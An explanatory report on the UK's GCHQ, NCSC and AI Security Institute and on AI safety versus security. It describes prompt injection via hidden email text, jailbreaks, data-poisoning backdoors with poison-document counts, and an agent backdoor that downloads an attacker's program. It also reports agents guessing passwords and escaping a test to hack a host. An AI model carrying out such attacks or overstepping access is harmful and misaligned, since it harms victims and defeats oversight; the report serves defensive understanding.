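# GCHQ's role in AI security, and how AI security differs from AI safety

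## What are GCHQ, the NCSC and the AI Security Institute?

Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) is the United Kingdom's signals intelligence agency. It collects and analyses communications and other electronic signals, and helps protect the country's information from theft or deliberate damage. One part of GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises government, companies and the public on defending computer systems, many of which now contain artificial intelligence (AI). AI security means protecting AI systems from attack. AI safety concerns whether an AI system behaves acceptably when nobody is attacking it, and within the UK government it is mainly the responsibility of another organisation, the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's name can cause confusion, because the institute is not part of GCHQ and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

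### GCHQ and its legal functions

GCHQ's *About us* lists the agency's jobs as providing intelligence, protecting information and informing government policy. The first two come from the two functions given to GCHQ by section 3 of the *Intelligence Services Act 1994*, which also places it under the authority of a Secretary of State.

One of GCHQ's functions is gathering signals intelligence. It may monitor, use or interfere with electromagnetic, acoustic and other emissions and the equipment that produces them, so it can act on other people's equipment as well as listen. It may also obtain and pass on information from those sources and from encrypted material. It may do this only for national security, for the prevention or detection of serious crime, or for the country's economic well-being where the actions or intentions of people outside the British Islands are relevant to it.

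GCHQ's other function is to give advice and assistance on languages and on cryptography "and other matters relating to the protection of information and other material". The three-purpose limit does not apply to this function. As first passed, the *Intelligence Services Act 1994* let GCHQ advise the armed forces, UK government and Northern Ireland departments, and any other organisation approved through a procedure set by the prime minister. The amended text, in force by February 2017, lets GCHQ advise other organisations, individuals or the general public, in the UK or abroad, wherever it thinks this appropriate, so it can publish web guidance for small firms on securing their chatbots.

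Section 3 does not mention AI, and it fits some AI problems better than others. The data and files that make up an AI system are information, so protecting them from theft clearly falls under the advice function. Whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice has little to do with protecting information, and that question is hard to fit anywhere in the section.

The Secretary of State appoints a Director to run GCHQ. The Director must ensure that the agency obtains and discloses only the information its functions require, and that it does nothing to further the interests of any UK political party. The Director must also report to the prime minister every year.

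### The NCSC and its neighbours

GCHQ opened the NCSC in October 2016. Ciaran Martin, its chief executive at the time, explained in *Making the UK the safest place to live and do business online* (2016) that GCHQ had spent about five years raising awareness and learning to detect the worst attacks, but too many low-level ones still got through. The new centre brought together four existing groups: CESG (GCHQ's arm for protecting information), CERT-UK, the Centre for Cyber Assessment, and the cyber staff of the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure. Small firms, large organisations and government departments would have one place to go for help.

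The NCSC describes itself as the UK's National Technical Authority for cyber security. It publishes guidance and tools, leads the defence against the most advanced attackers, and helps victims of attacks limit the damage and restore their systems. But its legal function is to advise and assist, and nothing in section 3 lets it order a company to follow its advice.

MI5, the domestic security service, protects the UK from national security threats and, through its National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), advises organisations on physical and personnel security, according to MI5's *Protective security*. An AI company that feared theft would therefore go to the NCSC about its network and to the NPSA about its buildings and staff. The National Cyber Force carries out offensive cyber operations, disrupting adversaries by exploiting their reliance on digital technology, according to its *About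 us*. It is a partnership, dating from 2020, between GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence, the Secret Intelligence Service and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

### The AI Security Institute

AISI is a civilian research body outside the intelligence agencies. The government founded it in November 2023, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it three tasks: testing advanced AI systems, doing basic research on making them safer, and passing information between governments, companies and researchers. The early tests were to examine whether a system could help someone commit cybercrime or acquire a weapon, and whether it could harm society, for example through manipulation or bias. They were also to examine whether its protections against abuse would hold up, and whether it could escape human control, for example by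 deceiving its operators or copying itself. The paper put both safety and security in scope from the start. One reason it gave for having a state body do the work was that tests that touch on national security require very sensitive knowledge, which only governments can use.

The AI Security Institute now lists research on similar subjects, including how far AI can assist cyber attacks, how reliably AI systems behave as intended, and how people can oversee a system that does not. It says its budget is £66 million a year. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said it had over a hundred technical staff.

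AISI is part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government that supports the prime minister, according to its entry on GOV.UK, the government's main website. In July 2026 the government announced, in a fact sheet called *Machinery of Government changes*, that it would move AISI there from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and share out that department's functions among others. AISI's own website is out of date and still places it in the old department, even beneath de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which AISI's two directors published on 30 November.

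AISI is not a regulator. Its founding paper ruled out certifying any system as "safe" and left decisions about release to others. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), an opinion piece, points out that AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share their systems and depends on goodwill. Events in the autumn of 2026 support this. In September, according to the piece, press reports revealed that the White House had asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days.

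AISI can tell ministers what it finds. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read parts of the directors' letter to a committee of MPs. The letter warns that AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence that this is speeding up development, according to a transcript published by one of the MPs (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). AISI also thinks current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

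AISI is largely responsible for AI safety testing, according to the NCSC's technical director for security of AI research. Grant Powell, who interviewed her for BCS, the professional institute for computing, identifies her only as Kate. The NCSC joins in where that testing overlaps with cyber security, particularly on models with hacking skills and on how well a model's protections withstand attempts to get round them. The two organisations also share people. Adam Beaumont, once GCHQ's Chief AI Officer, has served as AISI's interim director.

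### Models, weights and agents

A *model* is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. It contains many numbers, often billions, called *weights*, which determine the output for each input.

*Training* is the process that sets a language model's weights, which start out random. The training software gives the model a stretch of text and has it predict what comes next. It then measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Further rounds of training then favour useful answers and refusals of harmful requests.

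A model's weights are a file, so anyone who copies the file has the model without paying for its training, though running a large model still takes powerful computers. Models are also hard to test. No programmer wrote down the model's behaviour, so nobody can yet read the weights and check what it will do in every case. Kate told Powell that it is unrealistic to test every capability or weakness of an AI system as one would test traditional software, and that the test environment always differs from the real one.

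A *prompt* is the material a model receives when someone uses it. It may contain the user's question, standing instructions from the company that built the product, and any documents needed for the answer, all in one stream.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or an email account, with little human supervision. Unlike a chatbot that only lists the trains to York, an agent can also buy the ticket. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a frontier model may no longer be one a year later.

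### Four ways a security agency meets AI

The most direct role is protecting AI systems themselves. Suppose a firm has an AI assistant that summarises its incoming email. A stranger sends an email with a line of white text on a white background, telling the assistant to forward the week's invoices to an outside address. No employee sees the line, but the assistant processes it with the rest of the email. Kate told Powell that this kind of attack was a particular worry, because language models do not fundamentally distinguish between data and instructions. The NCSC's job is to advise the firm on how to build the assistant so that such a message does little damage.

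A security agency also has to assess attackers who use AI, whose targets may be ordinary computer systems with no AI in them. In an everyday case, a criminal uses a model to find organisations that have not installed a known security fix, and to write the code that exploits the gap. The NCSC expects AI to increase the number and speed of such attacks, Kate said. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that there was evidence AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, The Straits Times reported, though it is unclear from the word "assisted" how much difference the AI made.

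Defenders can also use AI to search for old, unnoticed mistakes in the software behind a public service, such as a website for booking appointments, before a criminal finds them. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two pilots with frontier AI helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities across government systems. The pilots concern cyber defence and do not show how GCHQ uses AI in its intelligence work, but the agency has a Chief AI Officer, which suggests that it takes such uses seriously.

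Another area of advice is AI that acts out of control. Suppose a shop asks an agent to collect prices from its suppliers' websites. One site requires a password, and the agent guesses it and logs in. The supplier has suffered a break-in that no criminal planned and the shop never asked for. In a more serious case in July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, raised the case with the AI minister that September in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked whether the AI companies' voluntary commitments were still enough.

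In October the government announced that the NCSC and AISI were helping it work out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office warned that a major incident could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. The two bodies' work is hardest to separate in these incidents, because the victim needs the NCSC's help with a break-in and the cause is the kind of behaviour AISI studies.

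Specialists draw the boundaries between AI safety, AI security and misuse in different places, so this report uses working definitions. AI safety means ensuring that an AI system does not cause unacceptable harm through its own behaviour, whether or not anyone attacks it. AI security means protecting AI systems, their data and their weights from attack. Misuse means that a person uses a working AI system to do harm, for example to hack a company.

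## What is the difference between AI safety and AI security?

People often say that AI safety deals with accidents and AI security deals with attacks. This distinction works for most cases, but it is less clear when an attack causes an accident or when a person uses a system that works properly to do harm. Several researchers have tried to define the difference more carefully since 2024.

### Accident or attack

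Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish AI safety from AI security by intent. They define a system as safe if it avoids causing unintended harm, even when its inputs, goals, training data or working conditions are uncertain. It is secure if it withstands deliberate attacks and keeps its confidentiality (outsiders cannot read what they should not), integrity (outsiders cannot alter it) and availability (it keeps working for authorised users). A security problem therefore needs something of value (such as a model's weights), a weakness in its protection, and an adversary who wants to exploit that weakness; without the adversary, any remaining problem is one of safety.

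Their main example is sending a message. Alice sends Bob a number over a line where noise may change it, so she adds a checksum, a short value that anyone can calculate from the message by a public rule. A simple rule is to add up the digits and keep the last digit of the total. For 417 the total is 12, so Alice sends 417 with the checksum 2. If noise turns the 7 into a 9, Bob receives 419, calculates a checksum of 4 (from 4 + 1 + 9 = 14) instead of 2, and asks Alice to send the number again. This rule misses some errors, such as two digits changing places, but real checksums catch far more.

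Now Eve intercepts the message because she wants Bob to read 917. The rule is public, so she calculates the new checksum, 7, and sends it with 917. Bob's check passes. A more elaborate checksum would not help, since Eve would calculate that one instead. Alice and Bob need a message authentication code, a value calculated from the message and a secret key that only they hold. Eve can still change the number, but without the key she cannot produce the code for the new number.

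Noise alters the message independently of the checksum, so the two rarely match afterwards, whereas Eve deliberately makes them match. The keyed code also detects noise, so this security measure doubles as a safety measure. But it cannot detect Alice's own mistakes. If she meant to write 471 but wrote another number, Bob receives the wrong number with a valid code.

Intent is a good guide to which tools to use, but it is more awkward as a way to define safety and security. Lin and colleagues' definition of safety covers only unintended harm. Yet they call the hijacking of a self-driving car a security breach and the resulting crash a safety failure, even though the hijacker intends the crash. The crash fits their definition only if "unintended" means that the car's maker or owner did not intend it.

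Intent is also hard to observe, because a bored teenager and a criminal may type the same words. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) notes that some people feed provocative inputs to AI systems out of curiosity or for fun, and cites the failure of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, as an example.

### Harm to the world or harm to the system

Qi and colleagues start with what people are trying to protect. Safety work tries to prevent a system from harming the world around it, while security work tries to protect the system itself, and particular properties of it, from malicious outsiders. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, borrows a similar distinction from the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby, in which safety is about harm the system may do to its environment and security is about harm something in the environment may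 do to the system.

This account handles the hijacked car better. The attacker compromises the integrity of the car's software, which is a security failure, and the software then drives the car into a wall, which is a safety failure. One incident can be both, and here the security failure comes first. The account also explains why the theft of a model's weights is a serious security failure on the day it happens, even though nobody has been harmed yet.

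Some cases are hard to classify as safety or security. Suppose a model trained on a company's customer emails recites one customer's home address in response to an innocent question. Nobody attacked the model, so judged by intent this is a safety failure. But Qi and colleagues list the confidentiality of training data among the properties that security protects, while also tying security to malicious outsiders, so their account does not clearly settle the matter. Under either label, the remedy is to keep private emails out of the training data.

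### Average loss and worst-case loss

The two fields also measure success differently. Qi and colleagues describe safety work as reducing the average harm across the situations a system normally encounters, and security work as trying to limit the greatest harm an adversary can cause.

Let *x* be an input to a model, such as a user's request. Let *p(x)* be the share of ordinary requests that consist of that input. Let *L(x)* be the loss, which is 1 if the model's answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The average loss is then

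average loss = Σ *p(x)* × *L(x)*, added up over all ordinary inputs.

Let *A* be the set of inputs that an attacker is able to find and send. The worst-case loss is

worst-case loss = max *L(x)*, taken over all inputs in *A*.

If each harmful answer counts as a loss of 1 and every other answer as 0, a model that fails harmfully on 1 in 100,000 ordinary requests has an average loss of 0.00001. At a million requests a day, its users can expect 10 harmful answers a day. But an attacker who knows one failing input can send it a thousand times and get a thousand harmful answers, because the loss on that input is 1, the worst case.

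The developer now fixes most of the failures, and the rate falls to 1 in a million. Ordinary users see one harmful answer a day instead of ten. If the fixes happen to cover the attacker's input, she has to look for another. But as long as she can still reach one failing input, the worst-case loss is still 1.

The average can be zero while the worst case is 1. Some attacks use strings of characters that no ordinary user would type. For those inputs *p(x)* is zero, so they add nothing to the average however badly the model responds. Testing with ordinary requests will not reveal them either. Even when failures do occur in normal use, a tester who tries 10,000 random requests at the original failure rate has about a 90% chance of seeing none. An attacker searches for failures and improves on whatever nearly worked, rather than picking requests at random.

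Real models often give different answers to the same input, so a harmful prompt that fails once may work on a later try. If it works one time in five, an attacker who tries it ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success.

According to Qi and colleagues, the usual way of training a language model to refuse harmful requests aims to reduce its average loss. Developers collect many examples of prohibited requests and train the model to refuse them, which makes failure rarer on similar requests. Adversarial training aims to reduce the worst-case loss instead. It repeatedly searches for the input that does the most damage to the current model and trains the model to withstand it.

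Taken literally, worst-case loss is too harsh to be very informative. AISI found that safeguards on leading models had improved, but every system it tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). By the formula, all those systems would score 1 both before and after the improvement. It is more useful to treat *A* as dependent on the attacker's skill, time and money, because most attackers will never find a bypass if finding one takes a month instead of an hour.

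Qi and colleagues argue for judging each safeguard separately against accidents and against attackers, because one that a determined attacker can defeat may still prevent many accidents. They warn that organisations preoccupied with strong adversaries may overlook cheap measures of this kind.

### Safe but insecure, secure but unsafe

An AI system can be safe without being secure, and vice versa. Lin and colleagues mention a self-driving car that is safe in normal conditions but can be hacked remotely. It might drive for years without an accident because nobody has tried to take it over, but driving more carefully would not make it harder to hack. They also mention a medical AI system that protects its data well but has built-in biases. It might keep every patient's record confidential and still miss a disease more often in one group of patients than in another, which stronger encryption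 would not correct.

Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, extends the idea of "secure but unsafe" to the AI companies' own safety policies. Singhal begins with established definitions. An international standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what counts as tolerable depends on society's values at the time. Computer scientists often define security as the enforcement of a policy that sorts a system's possible states into authorised and unauthorised ones. Any entry into an unauthorised state is a breach.

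Society sets the standard for safety, while a system's owner sets the standard for security. Safety also covers machines, people and foreseeable misuse together, whereas a security policy often protects the boundary of a single component. Safety work can stop when the remaining risk is tolerable, at least until conditions change, but security work against an adversary who keeps adapting has no natural end. Singhal gives the example of a gun in a safe that only its owner can open. The gun is secure, but whether people are safe from it depends on laws, training and the owner's conduct.

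Singhal argues that, by this measure, the leading AI developers' safety frameworks are mostly about security. Each developer sets thresholds and checks whether its model stays within them. A model could stay within every threshold while the product built on it harms people in ways the thresholds do not cover.

This is a useful warning that calling a system "secure" doesn't specify whose policy it follows. A chatbot whose owner permits it to recommend drug doses can be completely secure and still recommend the wrong ones. Singhal's standard for safety is harder to apply because societies seldom state how much risk they will accept from a new technology, and people disagree about it. Singhal also concedes that engineers can design security across a whole system, and that keeping a model away from dangerous tools can lower real risk without proving the system safe.

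If a model evades its developer's control without any human attacker, Lin and colleagues would call that a safety failure, because the cause is a misaligned objective. For Singhal it resembles a security breach, because the model has crossed a boundary that its owner set. This disagreement matters in practice when an AI agent breaks into someone else's computer unprompted.

### Broader uses of both terms

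Many official documents use "AI safety" to cover much more than accidents. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had contributions from over a hundred independent experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries, defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". The 2025 edition also counted misuse as a safety matter. Under this definition, a fraudster who asks a chatbot for a convincing scam email creates a safety problem, even though the chatbot works as its user wants. The 2026 report defines security more narrowly, as resilience to technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak of the model's source code.

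A broad term is convenient for a document meant to cover every serious risk, but it can also mislead. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who call for "AI safety" regulation and assume this includes defence against attackers. Officials who usually separate safety from security could then write rules that cover only accidents.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for an even broader definition, under which research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation as well as catastrophe. Part of their reason is that a field's boundaries affect who receives funding and whom governments consult as experts. They see no good reason to reserve those benefits for people who study catastrophic risks from future systems. This is a fair argument about a research community, but it is less helpful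 to an engineer deciding whether to test a product with typical requests or hire someone to attack it.

According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), AI companies have drifted away from what "safety" means in fields such as defence, where it centres on protecting lives, the environment and critical assets. Engineers in those fields ask whether a particular system will work reliably in a particular place. AI developers propose to rely instead on broad tests of a model's capabilities, which do not show this.

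People now use "AI security" for protecting AI systems, for defending any computer system against attackers who use AI, and for the place of AI in national security. This is a change from February 2025, when Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reported that experts all agreed that the term meant protecting models from outside threats such as hacking and data theft, and disagreed only about "safety".

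*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers most of this ground with one definition, which includes guarding model weights, measuring how much a model helps cyber attackers, using AI to improve defences, and containing AI agents that may be malicious. According to the paper, some people extend the term further, to national security strategy in general. Experts consulted for the paper ranked a standard vocabulary ninth among the most cost-effective things the field could do. Some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services and stand to gain from a wide definition of the field, though that is no reason to doubt that the terms are confusing.

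AI security is clearly distinct from AI safety only in its narrow meaning of protecting AI systems. A hospital that defends its network against criminals who use AI tools may own no AI. National security can include accidents, such as a malfunctioning model shutting down part of the electricity grid.

### Is security a precondition for safety?

The NCSC's *AI and cyber security*, guidance for managers from February 2024, calls cyber security "a necessary precondition" for the safety, privacy, fairness and reliability of AI systems. The same sentence appears in international guidelines from November 2023, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) also published. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* uses the phrase "essential precondition" instead.

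Security is not literally a precondition for safety, because an insecure system can be safe. For example, a museum might use a model to sort photographs of moths on an old laptop with a weak password and no internet connection. The laptop is insecure but safe, because nobody has a reason to attack it and a successful attack would hurt no one. Qi and colleagues make the more careful claim that security is "oftentimes" a precondition for safety.

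Zhao discusses a slogan from safety engineering, "if it is not secure, it is not safe", and explains that it means a security problem can defeat an argument for safety, not that the two words are synonyms. Suppose the maker of a self-driving car argues that it has a countermeasure for every hazard it has identified. An attacker then gets past the check on software updates and installs an update that changes how the car detects objects. The argument for safety has failed even if the car never hits anything, because the maker's tests, however good, were of different software from what is now in the car. According to Zhao, guidance from the NPSA, MI5's protective security arm, also states that a safety argument is incomplete if it ignores security.

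So if an attack on a system is possible and could cause harm, showing that the system is safe requires showing that it is reasonably secure. This applies to a large share of the AI systems that businesses connect to the internet, so the NCSC's sentence is sound advice for its readers. But a secure system is not necessarily safe or fair. The guidance itself does not strictly separate safety from security, because it lists false answers and bias among AI's flaws under a heading about cyber security risks.

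Security also depends on safety. Lin and colleagues give the example of a model that is too trusting, which they treat as an alignment flaw. Such a model may never cause trouble among honest users, but it is easier to manipulate with hidden instructions like those in the white-text email, an attack called prompt injection. They add that propagandists could exploit a model's predictable biases. Safety features can also give attackers a way in. Zhao mentions emergency maintenance passwords and remote diagnostic connections, which engineers install to deal with faults quickly.

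The two aims sometimes conflict. Lin and colleagues note that openness about how a model works helps attackers find its weaknesses as well as helping researchers find its faults. Training a model to resist attacks can also make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. An organisation that dealt with security before safety could therefore make its safety problem worse.

### Where does a jailbreak belong?

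A jailbreak is a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, for example by disguising a request for weapon-making instructions as part of a story. Specialists disagree about whether this is a safety failure or a security failure. Axios found that some experts class jailbreaks as a safety issue, along with deepfakes and biased decisions. Bengio and colleagues also seem to favour this view. They define robustness as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, explicitly including resistance to malicious users. Their definition of security refers to "technical interference", which does not fit jailbreaks well because the user only types a prompt and does not break into a system.

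Qi and colleagues argue that jailbreaks are a security problem. They were responding to critics who thought jailbreaks overrated because a chatbot's instructions for building a bomb tended to be naive and impractical. They reply that the safeguard is a property of the system that its owner wants to protect, so security has failed if an attacker can break it, even if the chatbot's answer is useless. They also argue that the problem is worth studying early, because the same broken safeguard would release more dangerous material as models improved.

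This argument has become stronger since 2024. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The critics' point about useless answers is a weak reason to be complacent about such models.

British officials now treat jailbreaks largely as a security matter. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) says its search for weaknesses in safeguards helps developers make their systems more secure. AISI and the NCSC have also explored how far the established practice for software flaws could work for safeguards, as AISI explains in *From bugs to bypasses*. Under that practice, an outsider who finds a flaw reports it to the maker, who gets a chance to fix it. Both bodies thought it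 could be useful to pay outsiders for such reports, as OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to do, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak to the developer, and that developers who do accept reports grade them by their own unclear standards. It proposes public reporting channels and a published severity scale, and later an independent clearing house that would assess reports and warn everyone affected.

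A severity scale like this is probably the most sensible way to settle the dispute. Defeating the safeguard is a security failure, which is reason enough to report it. How urgently the developer should act depends on how much harm the model's answer could do. Using that answer to hurt people is misuse.

### One word in Chinese

Chinese and Russian each have a single common word for both safety and security, *anquan* and *bezopasnost*. This has caused difficulty in talks about nuclear weapons. Qi and colleagues recount that American officials often found it more feasible to share nuclear safety technology with other countries than nuclear security technology, because discussing security could expose weaknesses in their own systems, so they had to be very clear about which they were offering. An international agreement on "AI safety" could run into the same problem if one government thinks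 it covers accidents and another expects it to cover defence against attackers.

Zhao, who works at Wuhan University, wants Chinese engineers to use *anbao*, a word for protective arrangements such as guarding an embassy, when they mean security. Existing laws and standards would keep their names. Zhao worries that if the documents for a self-driving car mention only *anquan* problems, reviewers may ask whether the maker has considered every hazard without asking who might tamper with the software updates.

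Zhao also argues that safety and security are worth distinguishing even if they are now closely intertwined, just as doctors need different words for causes, symptoms and treatments, which are intertwined too.

### The case against a rigid line

The objection is strongest for AI agents, which act as well as answer questions. According to *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026), the distinction "collapses" for agents. An attacker can make a well-aligned agent harmful by planting false material in its memory, while a well-defended agent with bad goals can do harm that its defences do not detect. Both points are right, but they do not show that the distinction collapses. An agent can have either safety or security without the other, so a developer who checked for only one would miss some of the dangers.

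Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Axios that overly rigid definitions could backfire, because problems classified as mere "bias" or "content" can quickly get out of hand. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that involves both safety and security, because it gets past a model's content filters and steals its training data at the same time. The report defines safety and security separately but puts both in one catalogue of threats, so that a single team can see the whole attack. Cisco sells security products and has a commercial interest in a combined framework, but the reasoning holds for any organisation whose safety and security staff seldom talk to each other.

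AI safety and AI security tend to remain distinct even when researchers group them together. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of how to test AI agents, puts them under one heading because both set limits on what an agent may do. Of the 61 papers under that heading, 23 deal with functional safety, 29 with attacks and only 9 with both. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), another survey, adopts the definitions of Lin and colleagues but groups the remedies for security with those for privacy, since both rely on access rules, encryption and monitoring.

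The most persuasive argument against a rigid line is that one rule can serve both safety and security. According to *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), the same restriction on an agent can be either kind of requirement, depending on the risk one has in mind. For example, a shop might forbid its customer service agent to refund more than £100 without asking a manager. That limits the damage when the agent misreads an order, and it also limits what a fraudster can talk the agent into. The shop needs only one rule, but it should test for both risks. It can check for mistakes by running a large sample of ordinary refund requests, and for fraud by asking someone to try to get £1,000 out of the agent, perhaps by claiming ten refunds of £100.

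## How can an AI system be attacked?

An AI system runs on ordinary computers, so a stolen password or an unpatched server exposes it as it would any other software. It also has weaknesses from how developers build and use models. A model's behaviour depends on training data, much of it written by strangers. The model accepts almost any input, including input designed to mislead it. Its weights are a file that a thief can copy, and they can retain pieces of the training data. A language model also receives its instructions and the material it should work on as one stream of text.

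### Data poisoning and backdoors

In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in a model's training data. If the developer collects text from the public web, the attacker can do this by publishing a web page, without access to the developer's computers. The aim is often a backdoor, meaning that the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase, and then does what the attacker chose. The planted documents pair the trigger with that behaviour, and the model learns the pairing as it would any other pattern in the text. Ordinary testing seldom reveals a backdoor, because the testers don't know the trigger.

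Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of a model's training data, such as 0.1%, to poison it. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by AISI, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for AI. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, including 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. Each poisoned document consisted of an extract from an ordinary text, then the trigger, then random gibberish.

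With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and still wrote normally without it. With 100 documents the attack failed. The largest model had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the largest model trained on 260 billion, so the poisoned share was

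420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%.

At the old figure of 0.1%, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. The researchers also poisoned fine-tuning, a later and shorter round of training on chosen examples, to create a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

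The study has important limits. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is a nuisance rather than a danger, and the largest model tested had 13 billion weights, which is small for a frontier model. In a related test, a backdoor that switched the model's language slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They also placed the documents directly in the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters.

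Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often planted text would get past those filters if an attacker posted it as comments on other people's websites. They found comments on 3.4% of a large sample of web pages. Software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of those then survived a standard set of quality filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

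0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

To get 250 documents into the data, an attacker would have to try to comment on roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with software that posts comments automatically. The researchers simulated the comments rather than posting them, so websites' spam defences could make the real number higher.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives later training, using a much more dangerous behaviour than gibberish. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights on poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The trigger was a folder name containing the word "anthropic", which could easily occur on the computers of the attacker's intended targets. It was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's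 website. The largest model produced the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test requests containing the trigger. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests of ability, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

This attack needed far more than 250 poisoned documents. The main experiments poisoned 0.1% of the text, or about half a million documents. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a different trigger, a string of rare characters, the attack worked on only 1.4% of requests. So 250 documents are not enough for every attack, and training a model to carry out a complicated action may take many more than training it to produce gibberish.

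The two 2026 studies also found opposite effects of model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept the backdoor better. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault, and found that later training removed more of it in larger models, the largest of which had 1.3 billion weights. The results may differ because ordinary training conversations can correct a general preference but seldom contain the secret trigger that activates a backdoor. Neither study used a model of frontier size, so it is unclear which result would hold at that scale.

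Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data to poisoned training data can strengthen the poison's effect. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but they carried faint traces of the instruction. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists made for other users, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time, whatever he asked about, and still answered everyone else in English.

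The proposed explanation is statistical. It treats the tendency to speak German as *a* + *b*, where *a* is the part the model links to the task of continuing lists and *b* is the part it links to the name Michael. The poisoned examples always contain both the task and the name, so they determine only the total, and training tends to link most of it to the task. The clean examples contain the task without the name or the German influence, which pushes *a* towards zero and leaves *b* to account for the whole tendency.

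The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at tests, each with an instruction to cheat. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the model was given that instruction. A company that checks a purchased dataset by training a model on it alone could therefore miss a backdoor that appears once it is mixed with other data.

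Developers can reduce the risk by preferring sources they know, removing public comments before training, and testing models trained on the full mixture. But a filter must catch almost every poisoned document if a few hundred are enough for an attack. Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, which works whatever the trigger is.

### Inputs crafted to cause errors

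An attacker can also leave the training alone and look for an input that the finished model gets wrong. Suppose a website uses a model to block banned photos. The model multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the results and blocks the photo if the total is too high. The photo has 10,000 pixels, half with a weight of 0.1 and half with −0.1. The attacker changes each pixel's brightness by 0.01, which is too little for a person to notice.

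If the changes are random, most of them cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.1. An attacker who knows the weights can darken every pixel with a positive weight and brighten every pixel with a negative one. Every change then lowers the score, by a total of

10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10.

That is a hundred times the effect of random noise of the same size. Real image models are more complicated, but they have the same weakness, because an attacker can choose many tiny changes whose effects add up. So a model that copes well with blurry photos may still fail against an attacker.

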